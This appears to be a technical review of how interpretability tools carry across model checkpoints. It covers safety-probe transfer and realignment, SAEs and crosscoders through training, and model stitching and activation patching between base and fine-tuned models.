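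The angle between the old and new directions is a poor predictor of whether a probe will fail. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied safety probes from base models to their distilled successors, which had been trained on another model's outputs. The safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by at most 0.011. A probe 30 degrees off should keep about 87% of its signal (the cosine of the angle), but these kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that matter little for the classification.

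How well a probe transfers also depends on the token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) took probes for a text's authorship from base models and applied them to post-trained models in six families. The probes changed little at the positions of the text itself, but they transferred only partially at the last position, where the model forms its answer, and hardly at all for one model on one set of texts. Duan's probes also read the last token of the prompt, so they may show more damage than probes placed earlier would.

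### How well realignment repairs probes

To repair the probes, Duan fitted a map from updated activations back to the original ones for each combination of model, update and layer. The fit used unlabelled prompts that did not appear in the test. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. If realignment had failed, Duan would have tried more demanding repairs, ending with retraining the probe completely.

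The repair test covered 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching the right activations.

The success criterion is lenient, because a probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 is still above 0.70 without any repair. The AUC values are more convincing. For personal information, the AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 from its original 0.855, and the best label-free repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. For harmful prompts, the repair brought it to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Duan does not specify whether the maps were rotations or more general linear maps, so these results do not show how much of the change was a rotation.

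Realignment does less well in *Fighting the drift* (2026), an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe. It compares unchanged probes with probes retrained at each checkpoint, through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the two appeared after the supervised stage, which fits Heidari and colleagues' finding that their OLMo direction turned mainly between the base and supervised models. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap, but it sometimes levelled off below the retrained probe or did worse than the unchanged probe.

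Both failures have plausible explanations. A realigned probe can at best reproduce the old probe's readings, while a retrained one can also use information the model has recently learned to represent. The probe may also depend on weak directions, which have little influence on the fit. When the checkpoints differ only slightly, the error in the map can be larger than the change it is meant to correct.

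In Shire and Kim's comparison, realigned probes kept their ranking of prompts. At a fixed threshold, however, their false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge maps and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes maps.

### SAEs and steering vectors in other models

Early results suggested that SAEs might not need a map after fine-tuning. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of base models and used them unchanged on the chat versions. In Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction gave nearly the same loss as using an SAE trained on the chat model, although the base SAE used more features per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

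The SAEs failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions, and on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, such as the start-of-text token. The main comparison excludes these tokens. In Mistral, fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens fixed the problem with large activations, compared with the 800 million tokens needed to train an SAE from scratch.

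Kissane and colleagues concluded that the two models' residual streams are often very similar. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose instead that the base model's features remain relevant but fine-tuning repurposes them. A good reconstruction is compatible with both explanations, because it shows only that the old dictionary can still build the new activations.

Moving directions between models of different sizes is harder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained a map $xP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$ into the larger model together with a map $xP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$ back into the smaller one, and added a penalty that pushed each towards being the other's inverse. An SAE with encoder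 $W_e$ and decoder $W_d$ then becomes a new SAE for the larger model:

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that all their directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's activation space, so they miss anything outside it. They were still useful for starting training. On Pythia-160M, training from a transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the maps.

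Probes transferred better than SAEs. Across eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160M were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that make a Gemma model answer in a particular language. Some worked almost as well as the receiving model's own vectors, while others barely worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

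A direction can also gain a new effect in the model that receives it. Chen and colleagues transferred a feature from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the feature turns off an attention head, meaning that the head attends mostly to the first token of the text. In the medium model, it still turned off one head but also activated another. Testing a transferred feature only for its original role may therefore miss some of its effects.

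### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Another approach is to train a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once, which avoids fitting a map. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and later researchers applied them to checkpoints. Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matching their features is unreliable because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out*.

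The crosscoder reads the activations $x_c$ of the same token at every checkpoint $c$ and combines them into one list of feature strengths $f$. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c x_c W_{\text{enc}}^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = f\,W_{\text{dec}}^c + b_{\text{dec}}^c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

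$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^c\rVert.$$

Feature $i$ therefore fires on the same tokens at every checkpoint, but its direction $W_{\text{dec},i}^c$ can differ. The length of this direction shows how strongly the feature is present. For two checkpoints, researchers often report the *relative decoder norm*, which is the later length divided by the sum of both lengths. Take a feature with the direction $(1, 0)$ at the early checkpoint:

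| Later direction | Relative decoder norm | Cosine with early direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.5 | 1 | unchanged |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | turned |
| $(0.6, 0)$ | 0.375 | 1 | faded |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | undefined | disappeared |

A feature with no early direction but a later one has a relative norm of 1, so it appears to be new.

### Features during pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. Some features were present in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Features that respond to the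 previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that detect a repeated sequence mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at the other 21, or 66% of the total.

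Ge and colleagues also found that feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, which they describe as a sharp turn. But many of these features barely existed before that step, and a decoder direction for an absent feature is mostly noise, so it would be nearly perpendicular to the later direction anyway. The directions after step 1,000 are more informative. They turned gradually and stayed clearly similar to their orientation just after that step, consistent with the partial rotation McCann measured between step 3,000 and the end of training. As with the OLMo direction, cosines alone do not show whether the whole basis turned. Fitting one rotation to all the decoder directions at two checkpoints would help to determine this.

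Other evidence points to a reorganisation at about this time. When He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the output matrix of Pythia models instead of their activations, they found that the matrix changed most between about steps 500 and 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own output matrix wrongly ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the finished model's output matrix to the same activation gave "are". The activation already contained the information, but the model's output did not yet reflect it, so a feature can appear well before it affects behaviour.

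A feature's length doesn't measure its effect on behaviour either. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore estimated how much removing each feature would reduce a model's preference for the correct verb form. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across the checkpoints. The table gives four features of Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

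| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often responded to particular word parts, and later ones to grammatical categories. The model's accuracy was already above 90% at 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but some of the features it relied on still changed.

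Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few dozen features from Pythia-160M was enough to disrupt its choice of the correct verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" at checkpoints throughout training. But three features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase, were each the most important at different checkpoints.

The scores from Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients instead of measuring each removal directly. The shares also ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look shared.

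### How crosscoders misreport features

The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature has true strength $a$ at one checkpoint and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $u$. If nothing else changes, training minimises $(a - u)^2 + \lambda u$, which gives $u = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature that grew from 0.1 to 1 gets strengths of 0 and 0.9. The relative decoder norm is then 1, as if the feature had been absent from the early checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses such artefacts in comparisons of base and chat models, where earlier work had reported concepts with no direction in the base model.

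Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong features, so it shrinks them less. But it still shrinks weak features, including those that are only beginning to form.

A feature can also look new because it has started to fire on slightly different tokens. The crosscoder uses the same activation strengths for all checkpoints, so it may represent the old and new versions as separate features, one that fades and one that appears. Ge and colleagues saw this splitting in rare cases, among very active features with similar meanings and directions.

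The opposite error is to report a feature as shared when the early checkpoint lacks it. Feature strengths come from all the checkpoints together, so the later model's activations alone can make a feature fire. The early decoder then learns whatever in the early activations tends to occur with that feature. For example, if the early model recognises French but only the later one recognises French legal text, the legal feature may still get a direction in the early decoder, unless a separate feature for French accounts for the early model's French activations.

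To test whether the length of a feature's decoder direction measures the feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict when the feature fires. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. This supports using length as a measure of strength, at least in the small crosscoder they tested, which had 6,144 features.

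Growth in all of a model's activations during training is another possible source of error, because it makes every feature seem to strengthen. He and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each checkpoint's data first. They also point out that multiplying a feature's strengths by a constant and dividing its decoders by the same constant leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One can therefore compare a feature's decoder lengths across checkpoints, but not with those of another feature.

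A crosscoder matches features by when they fire, regardless of what later layers do with them. Ge and colleagues argue that it will not merge unrelated features, because their different firing patterns would interfere with reconstruction. That argument doesn't apply to two signals that fire on the same tokens but have different effects. If training replaced one with the other, the crosscoder would represent both as a single feature whose direction had changed. Removing the feature separately at each checkpoint and comparing the effects on the output could reveal the difference.

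## How are two checkpoints stitched together, and what has it shown?

Model stitching runs one checkpoint's upper layers on another checkpoint's activations. This tests whether the later layers can use those activations, which a crosscoder does not test. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Retraining such a network on the same data gives different weights, and they wanted to know whether the difference was genuine or only apparent. They treated two networks as equivalent if parts of one could replace parts of the other without loss of performance, and they called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

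### The stitched network and its penalty

Let $A_{\le\ell}$ be the first $\ell$ layers of checkpoint A, including the embedding, and let $B_{>\ell}$ be the remaining layers of checkpoint B, including its output matrix. With a map $T$ between them, the stitched network is

$$F(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(T(A_{\le\ell}(x))\big).$$

In a transformer, $T$ acts on the residual stream at the junction in the same way for every token. Both halves stay frozen, and only $T$ is fitted.

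Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result by its *stitching penalty*, which is the loss of the stitched network minus the loss of B:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}(F) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

A penalty of zero means that B's upper layers do as well with A's activations as with B's own, and a negative penalty means that they do better. (The paper once writes "non-negative" where its definition requires the opposite sign.) When $T$ is trainable, $\mathcal{L}(F)$ is the lowest loss that any allowed map achieves. Gradient descent may miss the best map, so the measured penalty can be too high.

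The penalty depends on which checkpoint supplies the upper layers. Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 and a late one a loss of 2.5.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Loss of the stitched network | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | late | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| late | early | 2.7 | −0.3 |

In this invented example, both hybrids are better than the early checkpoint and worse than the late one, but their penalties have opposite signs. A penalty is therefore easier to interpret alongside the losses of both original checkpoints.

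### Choosing the map

The test is informative only if the map is simple. Lenc and Vedaldi pointed out that if A's lower layers lose no information about the input, some map always turns their activations into B's by undoing A's layers and applying B's. This holds however different the two networks are, so researchers restrict $T$, usually to one of four choices.

| Map at the junction | How researchers obtain it | Differences it can remove |
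|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | no fitting | none |
| Procrustes | closed formula, from paired activations | rotations and reflections |
| Affine, by direct matching | least squares, from paired activations | stretching, mixing and shifts as well |
| Affine, by task-loss matching | gradient descent on the stitched network's loss | the same kinds, but chosen for their effect on the output |

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the early checkpoint writes and reads feature A along $(1, 0)$. The later checkpoint is either a rotated copy, with A along $(0.6, 0.8)$, or one in which A has shrunk to $(0.6, 0)$. The table shows how strongly the early checkpoint's upper layers read A when they receive activations from each later checkpoint, ignoring normalisation.

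| Later checkpoint | Identity | Procrustes | Affine, direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotated twin | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| faded feature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The identity stitch gives the same result in both cases, but adding a Procrustes map distinguishes them. With an affine map, the results look the same again, because the map can strengthen the faded feature. Trying several maps, from least to most flexible, is therefore more informative than using only the most flexible one.

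Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways to fit an affine map $T$. *Direct matching* minimizes the squared error between $T(A_{\le\ell}(x))$ and B's own activations, so high-variance directions count most, even if they have little effect on the upper layers. *Task-loss matching* backpropagates through B's frozen upper layers and adjusts $T$ to improve the output. Directions then count according to their effect on the task, but the mapped activations may differ considerably from B's own.

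For task-loss matching, Csiszárik and colleagues mostly trained the stitched network to imitate B's outputs. They also tried the true labels, and the two losses were highly correlated. Training sometimes got stuck when $T$ started from random values, but starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently well.

### Why the two directions differ

Stitching checkpoint A into checkpoint B can succeed when stitching B into A fails. If a late checkpoint has learned a feature that an early one lacks, stitching late into early can still work, because the map can discard the feature or the early checkpoint's upper layers may not use it. In the other direction, the late checkpoint's upper layers may need the feature, and a linear map cannot supply information that the early activations do not encode linearly. CKA and the normalised Procrustes distance are symmetric, so they cannot be used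 to tell which checkpoint has more information.

A low penalty also needs baselines:

- *An untrained lower half* shows how much the upper layers and the map can achieve with random features. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for late junctions but a low one for early junctions. Success in the first few layers is therefore weak evidence that training produced the same features there.
- *A same-checkpoint stitch* joins the lower and upper layers of one checkpoint. Without a map it must reproduce that checkpoint exactly, which tests the code. With a trained map it shows how much the map gains or loses by itself.
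- *An unmapped stitch* shows whether the map was needed at all.

Bansal and colleagues also let much more than the map adapt, by freezing an untrained lower half and retraining all the layers above it. This test could not distinguish a random lower half from a trained one, so this kind of fine-tuning cannot replace a small stitching layer.

Layers that match under a simple map don't necessarily do the same job. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a layer could be stitched to all earlier layers of the receiving network, not just nearby ones.

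### Direct and task-loss matching in image networks

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of convolutional networks that differed in random seed and training data order. With task-loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks almost always came close to the accuracy of the receiving network. The worst result was 80% of that accuracy, when stitching after the first convolution. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed at several layers. In later layers, Procrustes maps were as accurate as unrestricted least-squares maps, even though least-squares maps have more freedom to stretch and mix activations.

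They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet, which contains images of everyday objects, into one trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The table gives accuracy relative to the receiving network at three of the nine layers tested.

| Junction | Face network into face network, direct | Same pair, task loss | ImageNet network into face network, direct | Same pair, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
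| 3b (early) | 98.7% | 99.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| 4d (middle) | 98.8% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| 5b (late) | 99.9% | 100.1% | 95.6% | 97.0% |

These percentages look better than they are because always guessing the more common answer already scores 87.6%. The late ImageNet stitch with task-loss matching keeps about 76% of the receiving network's advantage over that baseline, while the middle one with direct matching keeps only 47%.

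In the ImageNet result, a network that had never been trained on the face task could supply most of what the upper layers needed. When comparing checkpoints, a successful trained stitch is therefore not proof that the two networks learned the same task.

Csiszárik and colleagues also showed that a stitched network can perform well even when the mapped activations differ geometrically from the originals. They stitched a ResNet to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to keep the network's outputs while lowering the linear CKA between the original and mapped activations. Accuracy hardly changed even as CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between different ResNets after matching. The upper layers can therefore tolerate large changes in their input, as long as the changes avoid the directions those layers use.

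Training the map between different networks had a similar effect. Task-loss matching started from the least-squares solution and improved the outputs, but it moved the mapped activations further from the receiving network's own. Some increase in distance was inevitable because least squares had already minimised it. Still, the result means that the penalty of a task-loss stitch and the error of a direct fit measure different things and should be reported separately.

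The trained map is not unique. Csiszárik and colleagues averaged pairs of maps trained from different random starts. The averages worked about as well as the originals at most layers, but not at the first three. The entries of one trained map are therefore poor evidence of which feature corresponds to which.

### Lower layers with more training or more data

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to ask whether better networks learn better versions of the same representations. They worked mainly with the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. At each junction they trained a linear map on the image channels, with normalisation before and after it.

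Networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% more error. Three further experiments put stronger and weaker lower layers under the same upper layers.

| What varied | Lower layers from networks with | Upper layers from a network with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| training images | 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 beat the original 10,000-image network |
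| passes through the data | 40, 80 or 160 | 80 | later lower layers did better |
| width | 0.25, 1 or 2 times the standard | a narrower network | wider lower layers did better, but not the reverse |

The paper plots the gains without stating their sizes. Stitching had suggested that the first and last few layers needed little data, so in a related test Bansal and colleagues trained about half the layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full 50,000. The resulting network came within 2% to 3% of the accuracy of one trained normally.

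Each series includes a stitch between networks trained on the same number of images, such as lower layers trained on 10,000 feeding upper layers trained on 10,000. The map also learns from images, and if it learned from more than the upper layers had seen, it could improve the stitched network even if the lower layers' features were no better. Comparing the stitch that uses 25,000-image lower layers with the equal stitch removes most of that advantage.

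The experiment on training time comes closest to comparing checkpoints. After another 80 passes through the data, the lower layers were still compatible with the upper layers from earlier in training. The extra training evidently did little to replace the old features with ones that those upper layers could not use, even through a linear map.

The improvement is harder to attribute to better features because Bansal and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value halfway through training, at about pass 80, and cut it again three quarters of the way through. Lower learning rates reduce the random movement of the weights, so the later layers may have worked better partly because they were less noisy.

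CKA sometimes gave very different results from stitching. It fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, although lower layers trained on more data still helped a weaker network. Bansal and colleagues explain how this can happen. Adding 1,000 useless random coordinates to an activation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can discard them. Stitching is therefore less sensitive to irrelevant changes, but it also can't detect changes that its task does not test.

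### Stitching base and fine-tuned language models

Checkpoints that share their early training may not need a map. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock stitched the base and SFT checkpoints of two 32-layer language models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, by passing the residual stream from one checkpoint to the other unchanged. The aim was to find where fine-tuning had changed the models' judgement of whether a German text came from a person or an AI.

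Laubrock scored the judgements by *sensitivity*, $d'$, calculated from the log-odds a model gave to its two possible answers. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A $d'$ of 0.43 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62, and −0.50 to about 0.36. The test set contained 238 textbook summaries, half by people and half by an AI. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

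| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | base | base | 0.43 |
| Apertus | SFT | SFT | −0.04 |
| Apertus | first 8 from base | SFT | 0.59 [0.41, 0.80] |
| Apertus | first 8 from SFT | base | −0.50 [−0.74, −0.25] |
| OLMo 2 | base | base | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | SFT | SFT | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | first 16 from base | SFT | −0.01 [−0.15, 0.14] |
| OLMo 2 | first 6 from SFT | base | −0.48 |

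The hybrids mostly followed their lower layers, so fine-tuning had changed more than the last stage, where the model turns the information it holds into an answer. Finer steps showed the change building up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. In Apertus, both attention and feed-forward blocks contributed. Replacing only the attention blocks in the first eight SFT layers with the base model's gave a $d'$ of 0.17, replacing only the feed-forward blocks gave 0.18, and replacing both gave 0.59.

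Several checks support stitching without a map. Laubrock measured a linear CKA of 0.97 to 0.999 between the checkpoints' activations for the text itself, but CKA ignores rotations and so cannot show that the axes agree. The stitched models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, is better evidence. It stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2, whereas a large rotation of the whole residual stream would have raised it sharply. Such a rotation is therefore less likely to explain the 44 degrees that Heidari and colleagues measured between OLMo 3 Base and SFT, though OLMo 3 is a different generation from the OLMo 2 models that were stitched.

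Of the 18 hybrids tested for each model, 6 for Apertus and 4 for OLMo 2 scored reliably above or below both parents. Apertus with eight SFT layers at the bottom did worse than either parent. With one such layer, it did better than both, at 0.73.

As a control, Laubrock tested judgements of whether simple factual statements were true, which fine-tuning had changed little. Almost all the hybrids stayed within or very near their parents' range, so stitching does not disrupt every judgement. But these models were good at judging facts and close to chance at judging authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A fairer control would have used another judgement that was near chance and that fine-tuning had not changed.

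Results on a second set of texts, short chat messages, only partly matched the first. For these texts, the early layers were necessary for the effect of fine-tuning but not sufficient. Replacing the fine-tuned model's lower layers with base layers again removed most or all of the effect. With eight base layers, Apertus moved from −0.73 to −0.27, near its base value of −0.23. But putting eight SFT layers under the base model's upper layers did not produce the effect in either model, and 16 layers were needed.

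### Negated statements

Fine-tuning also improved the models' true-or-false answers to negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and stitching located this change higher in the network. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in both base models, but the base models' answers did not reflect this distinction. Laubrock stitched the checkpoints on 300 pairs of statements, for which the highest measurable $d'$ is 4.15.

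| Layers from the base model, under SFT layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| none (the SFT model) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| first 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| first 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| all (the base model) | 0.63 | −0.87 |

Replacing the first eight layers of the SFT model with base layers left the improvement intact, and replacing the first 16 removed it completely. In Apertus, replacing the first 12 removed most of it, leaving a $d'$ of 1.33. The opposite stitch, with SFT layers at the bottom of the base model, gave consistent results in Apertus, where $d'$ was 1.21 with eight SFT layers and 4.15 with 12. Most of the change therefore depends on layers 9 to 16.

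This is stronger evidence than the authorship result because the effect is much larger and, in Apertus, stitching in both directions points to the same layers. It also shows why a probe direction that survives fine-tuning is not enough to tell us how the model uses the information. The probes found the information both before and after fine-tuning, but the model used it correctly only after.

### Layers that carry a change without computing it

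Laubrock cautions that stitching shows which weights are enough to carry a difference into another network, but not where the network computes it. For instance, the lower SFT layers might only represent the question differently, and the base model's upper layers might then compute the new answer from that representation. The stitching result would point to the lower layers, even though the judgement happens in the upper layers.

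Exchanging fewer activations can narrow this down. Stitching at layer $\ell$ without a map has the same effect as replacing the entire residual stream at that layer with the other checkpoint's. *Activation patching* replaces it only at chosen token positions. At layer 16, Laubrock exchanged the activations either at the positions of the summary being judged or at those of the question and answer cue after it.

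| Model receiving the activations | Unpatched $d'$ | Other checkpoint's $d'$ | After exchanging the question and answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT | −0.04 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

Exchanging the activations at the summary's positions had almost no effect at this layer, so by then the difference lay in what the models had computed at the question's positions. In Apertus, the summary's positions carried part of the change at lower layers, up to layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer.

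For negated statements, the statement itself mattered more in OLMo 2 than in Apertus. Giving the base model the SFT activations for only the statement's tokens transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 in OLMo 2, compared with at most 23% in Apertus. Stitching had pointed to similar layers in both models even though the change acted through different parts of the prompt, so similar stitching curves can have different causes.

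Patching has a milder form of the same limitation as stitching. Activations at the answer cue contain everything those positions have gathered in earlier layers, so patching them shows where the difference is at that depth, but not which computation produced it.

### Swapping blocks in the middle of a network

Another variant replaces a window of layers and keeps the layers below and above it. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) swaps only feed-forward layers in this way, between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. *Represented but misread* cites it for joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, but *The Convergence Gap* does not include that test.

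Zhou measured when a model settles on its next token. At each layer $\ell$, a decoder turns the residual stream into a next-token distribution $p_\ell$. The *convergence gap* is the divergence of this distribution from the model's final one, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell \,\Vert\, p_L)$. In all six families tested, instruction-tuned models stayed further from their final prediction until later in the network. Zhou then swapped windows covering about 40% of the layers in five of these families and measured the resulting change in the gap over the last fifth of the network, in nats.

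| Swap | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned layers into the pretrained model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| pretrained layers into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Swapping the late window of layers had the largest effect in both directions, while random changes of matching size changed the gap by only 0.003 nats. But the late window includes the layers where Zhou measured the gap, so it was likely to have the largest effect. A follow-up check varied the width and position of the late window. Putting the full late window of tuned layers into the pretrained model raised the gap over the last fifth of the network by only 0.07 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. Putting pretrained layers into the tuned model still lowered the gap by 0.625 nats.

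The late swap also changed behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, the family with the largest effects. Judges preferred the ordinary tuned model to the version with late pretrained layers in 94.7% of comparisons on prompts that tested manner as an assistant. With the swap, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and the score on reasoning problems rose from 85% to 92.5%.

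These results do not contradict Laubrock's evidence for early and middle layers. Zhou measured how late a prediction settles, while Laubrock measured whether specific judgements were right, and Zhou's swaps left all the attention layers in place. A stitching test locates a change only for the output it measures. For example, a low penalty on ordinary text is weak evidence that a refusal mechanism survived, so a test for that has to measure refusals.

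### Folding a Procrustes map into the weights

A fitted rotation can also become part of the stitched network's weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by $W$, then

$$(xR)\,W = x\,(RW),$$

so replacing $W$ with $RW$ does the work of the map. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, a study from October 2026, uses this to find out which part of a network's weights makes earlier training useful for a new task.

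The researchers trained a seven-layer image network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, then new random labels for the same pictures. After about five passes on the first labels, each extra pass reduced the passes needed on the second by roughly one. To find the source of this benefit, they split each convolutional weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, $W = USV^\top$. They kept $S$ and $V$, which determine the covariance of the weights, and took $U$ from the network's initial weights.

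Changing $U$ changes the layer's outputs, so the next layer no longer receives the kind of activations it was trained on. At each layer, a Procrustes map folded into the next layer's weights corrected this mismatch.

When they kept the covariance, part of the benefit survived with the rotation, which was important for preserving it. In a second experiment, they kept only $U$ and reset $S$ and $V$, which also reset the covariance. The benefit disappeared, and the rotation did not help. The rotation could thus reconnect layers that still had their useful structure, but it could not replace lost structure. They tested only one small architecture and measured how quickly it memorised labels, so the results do not show that the same holds for behaviour in a language model.

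Folding is harder in a transformer because the residual stream carries the activations past the next layer to all later ones. Changing only the next layer's weights would therefore give the later layers activations in the wrong coordinates. For a Procrustes map, one can instead fold in the normalisation gains and then replace A's whole lower half with a rotated copy, which outputs $XR$ at the junction. Any shift between the averages can go into a bias. The result is an ordinary transformer with no extra matrix. A general affine map has to remain a separate layer at the junction, because RMSNorm does not commute with stretching.

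## Can a stitch work between networks that use different information?

A stitch can work between networks that use different information, at least in image classifiers. Researchers have stitched the lower layers of a network that recognises colours into one that recognises digits, and have replaced the lower layers with random noise, without losing any accuracy. These results challenge the common inference that if a stitched network performs well, its two halves must represent similar things. Bansal and colleagues, for example, expected stitching to fail between two networks with very different internal representations.

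The inference depends on three assumptions:

- The upper layers can do their job only if they receive the information they learned to use.
- The stitching layer translates this information into other coordinates and adds no computation of its own.
- If the stitched network performs well, the mapped activations resemble those the upper layers normally receive.

### Colour, shape and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the first assumption in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by controlling which cues their networks could learn. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained ResNet-18 networks on several versions. They then stitched each network's lower layers into a network that had learned to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. They trained and tested the map on images in which each digit always had the same background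 colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the digit. The table gives accuracy on these images when stitching before the first residual block.

| What the network supplying the lower layers had learned | Accuracy unstitched | Stitched into the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| digits, on random colours | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| colours, behind random digits | 100% | 99.9% |
| colours, with no digits in the images | 68.6% | 99.9% |

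The colour networks also beat the unstitched digit network at the four later junctions. But their lower layers might have passed on the shapes of the digits, even though they had not learned to use them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain colour patches into a classifier trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the map on colour patches alone. Accuracy was 100% at every junction, even though the upper layers had learned only from shapes and the patches contained none. The digit classifier scored 99.0% on its own task.

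They then repeated the test without a lower network. They drew one random vector for each of ten classes, added noise to it to make thousands of examples, and fed these to the stitching layer. The digit network again classified them at least as accurately as its own images.

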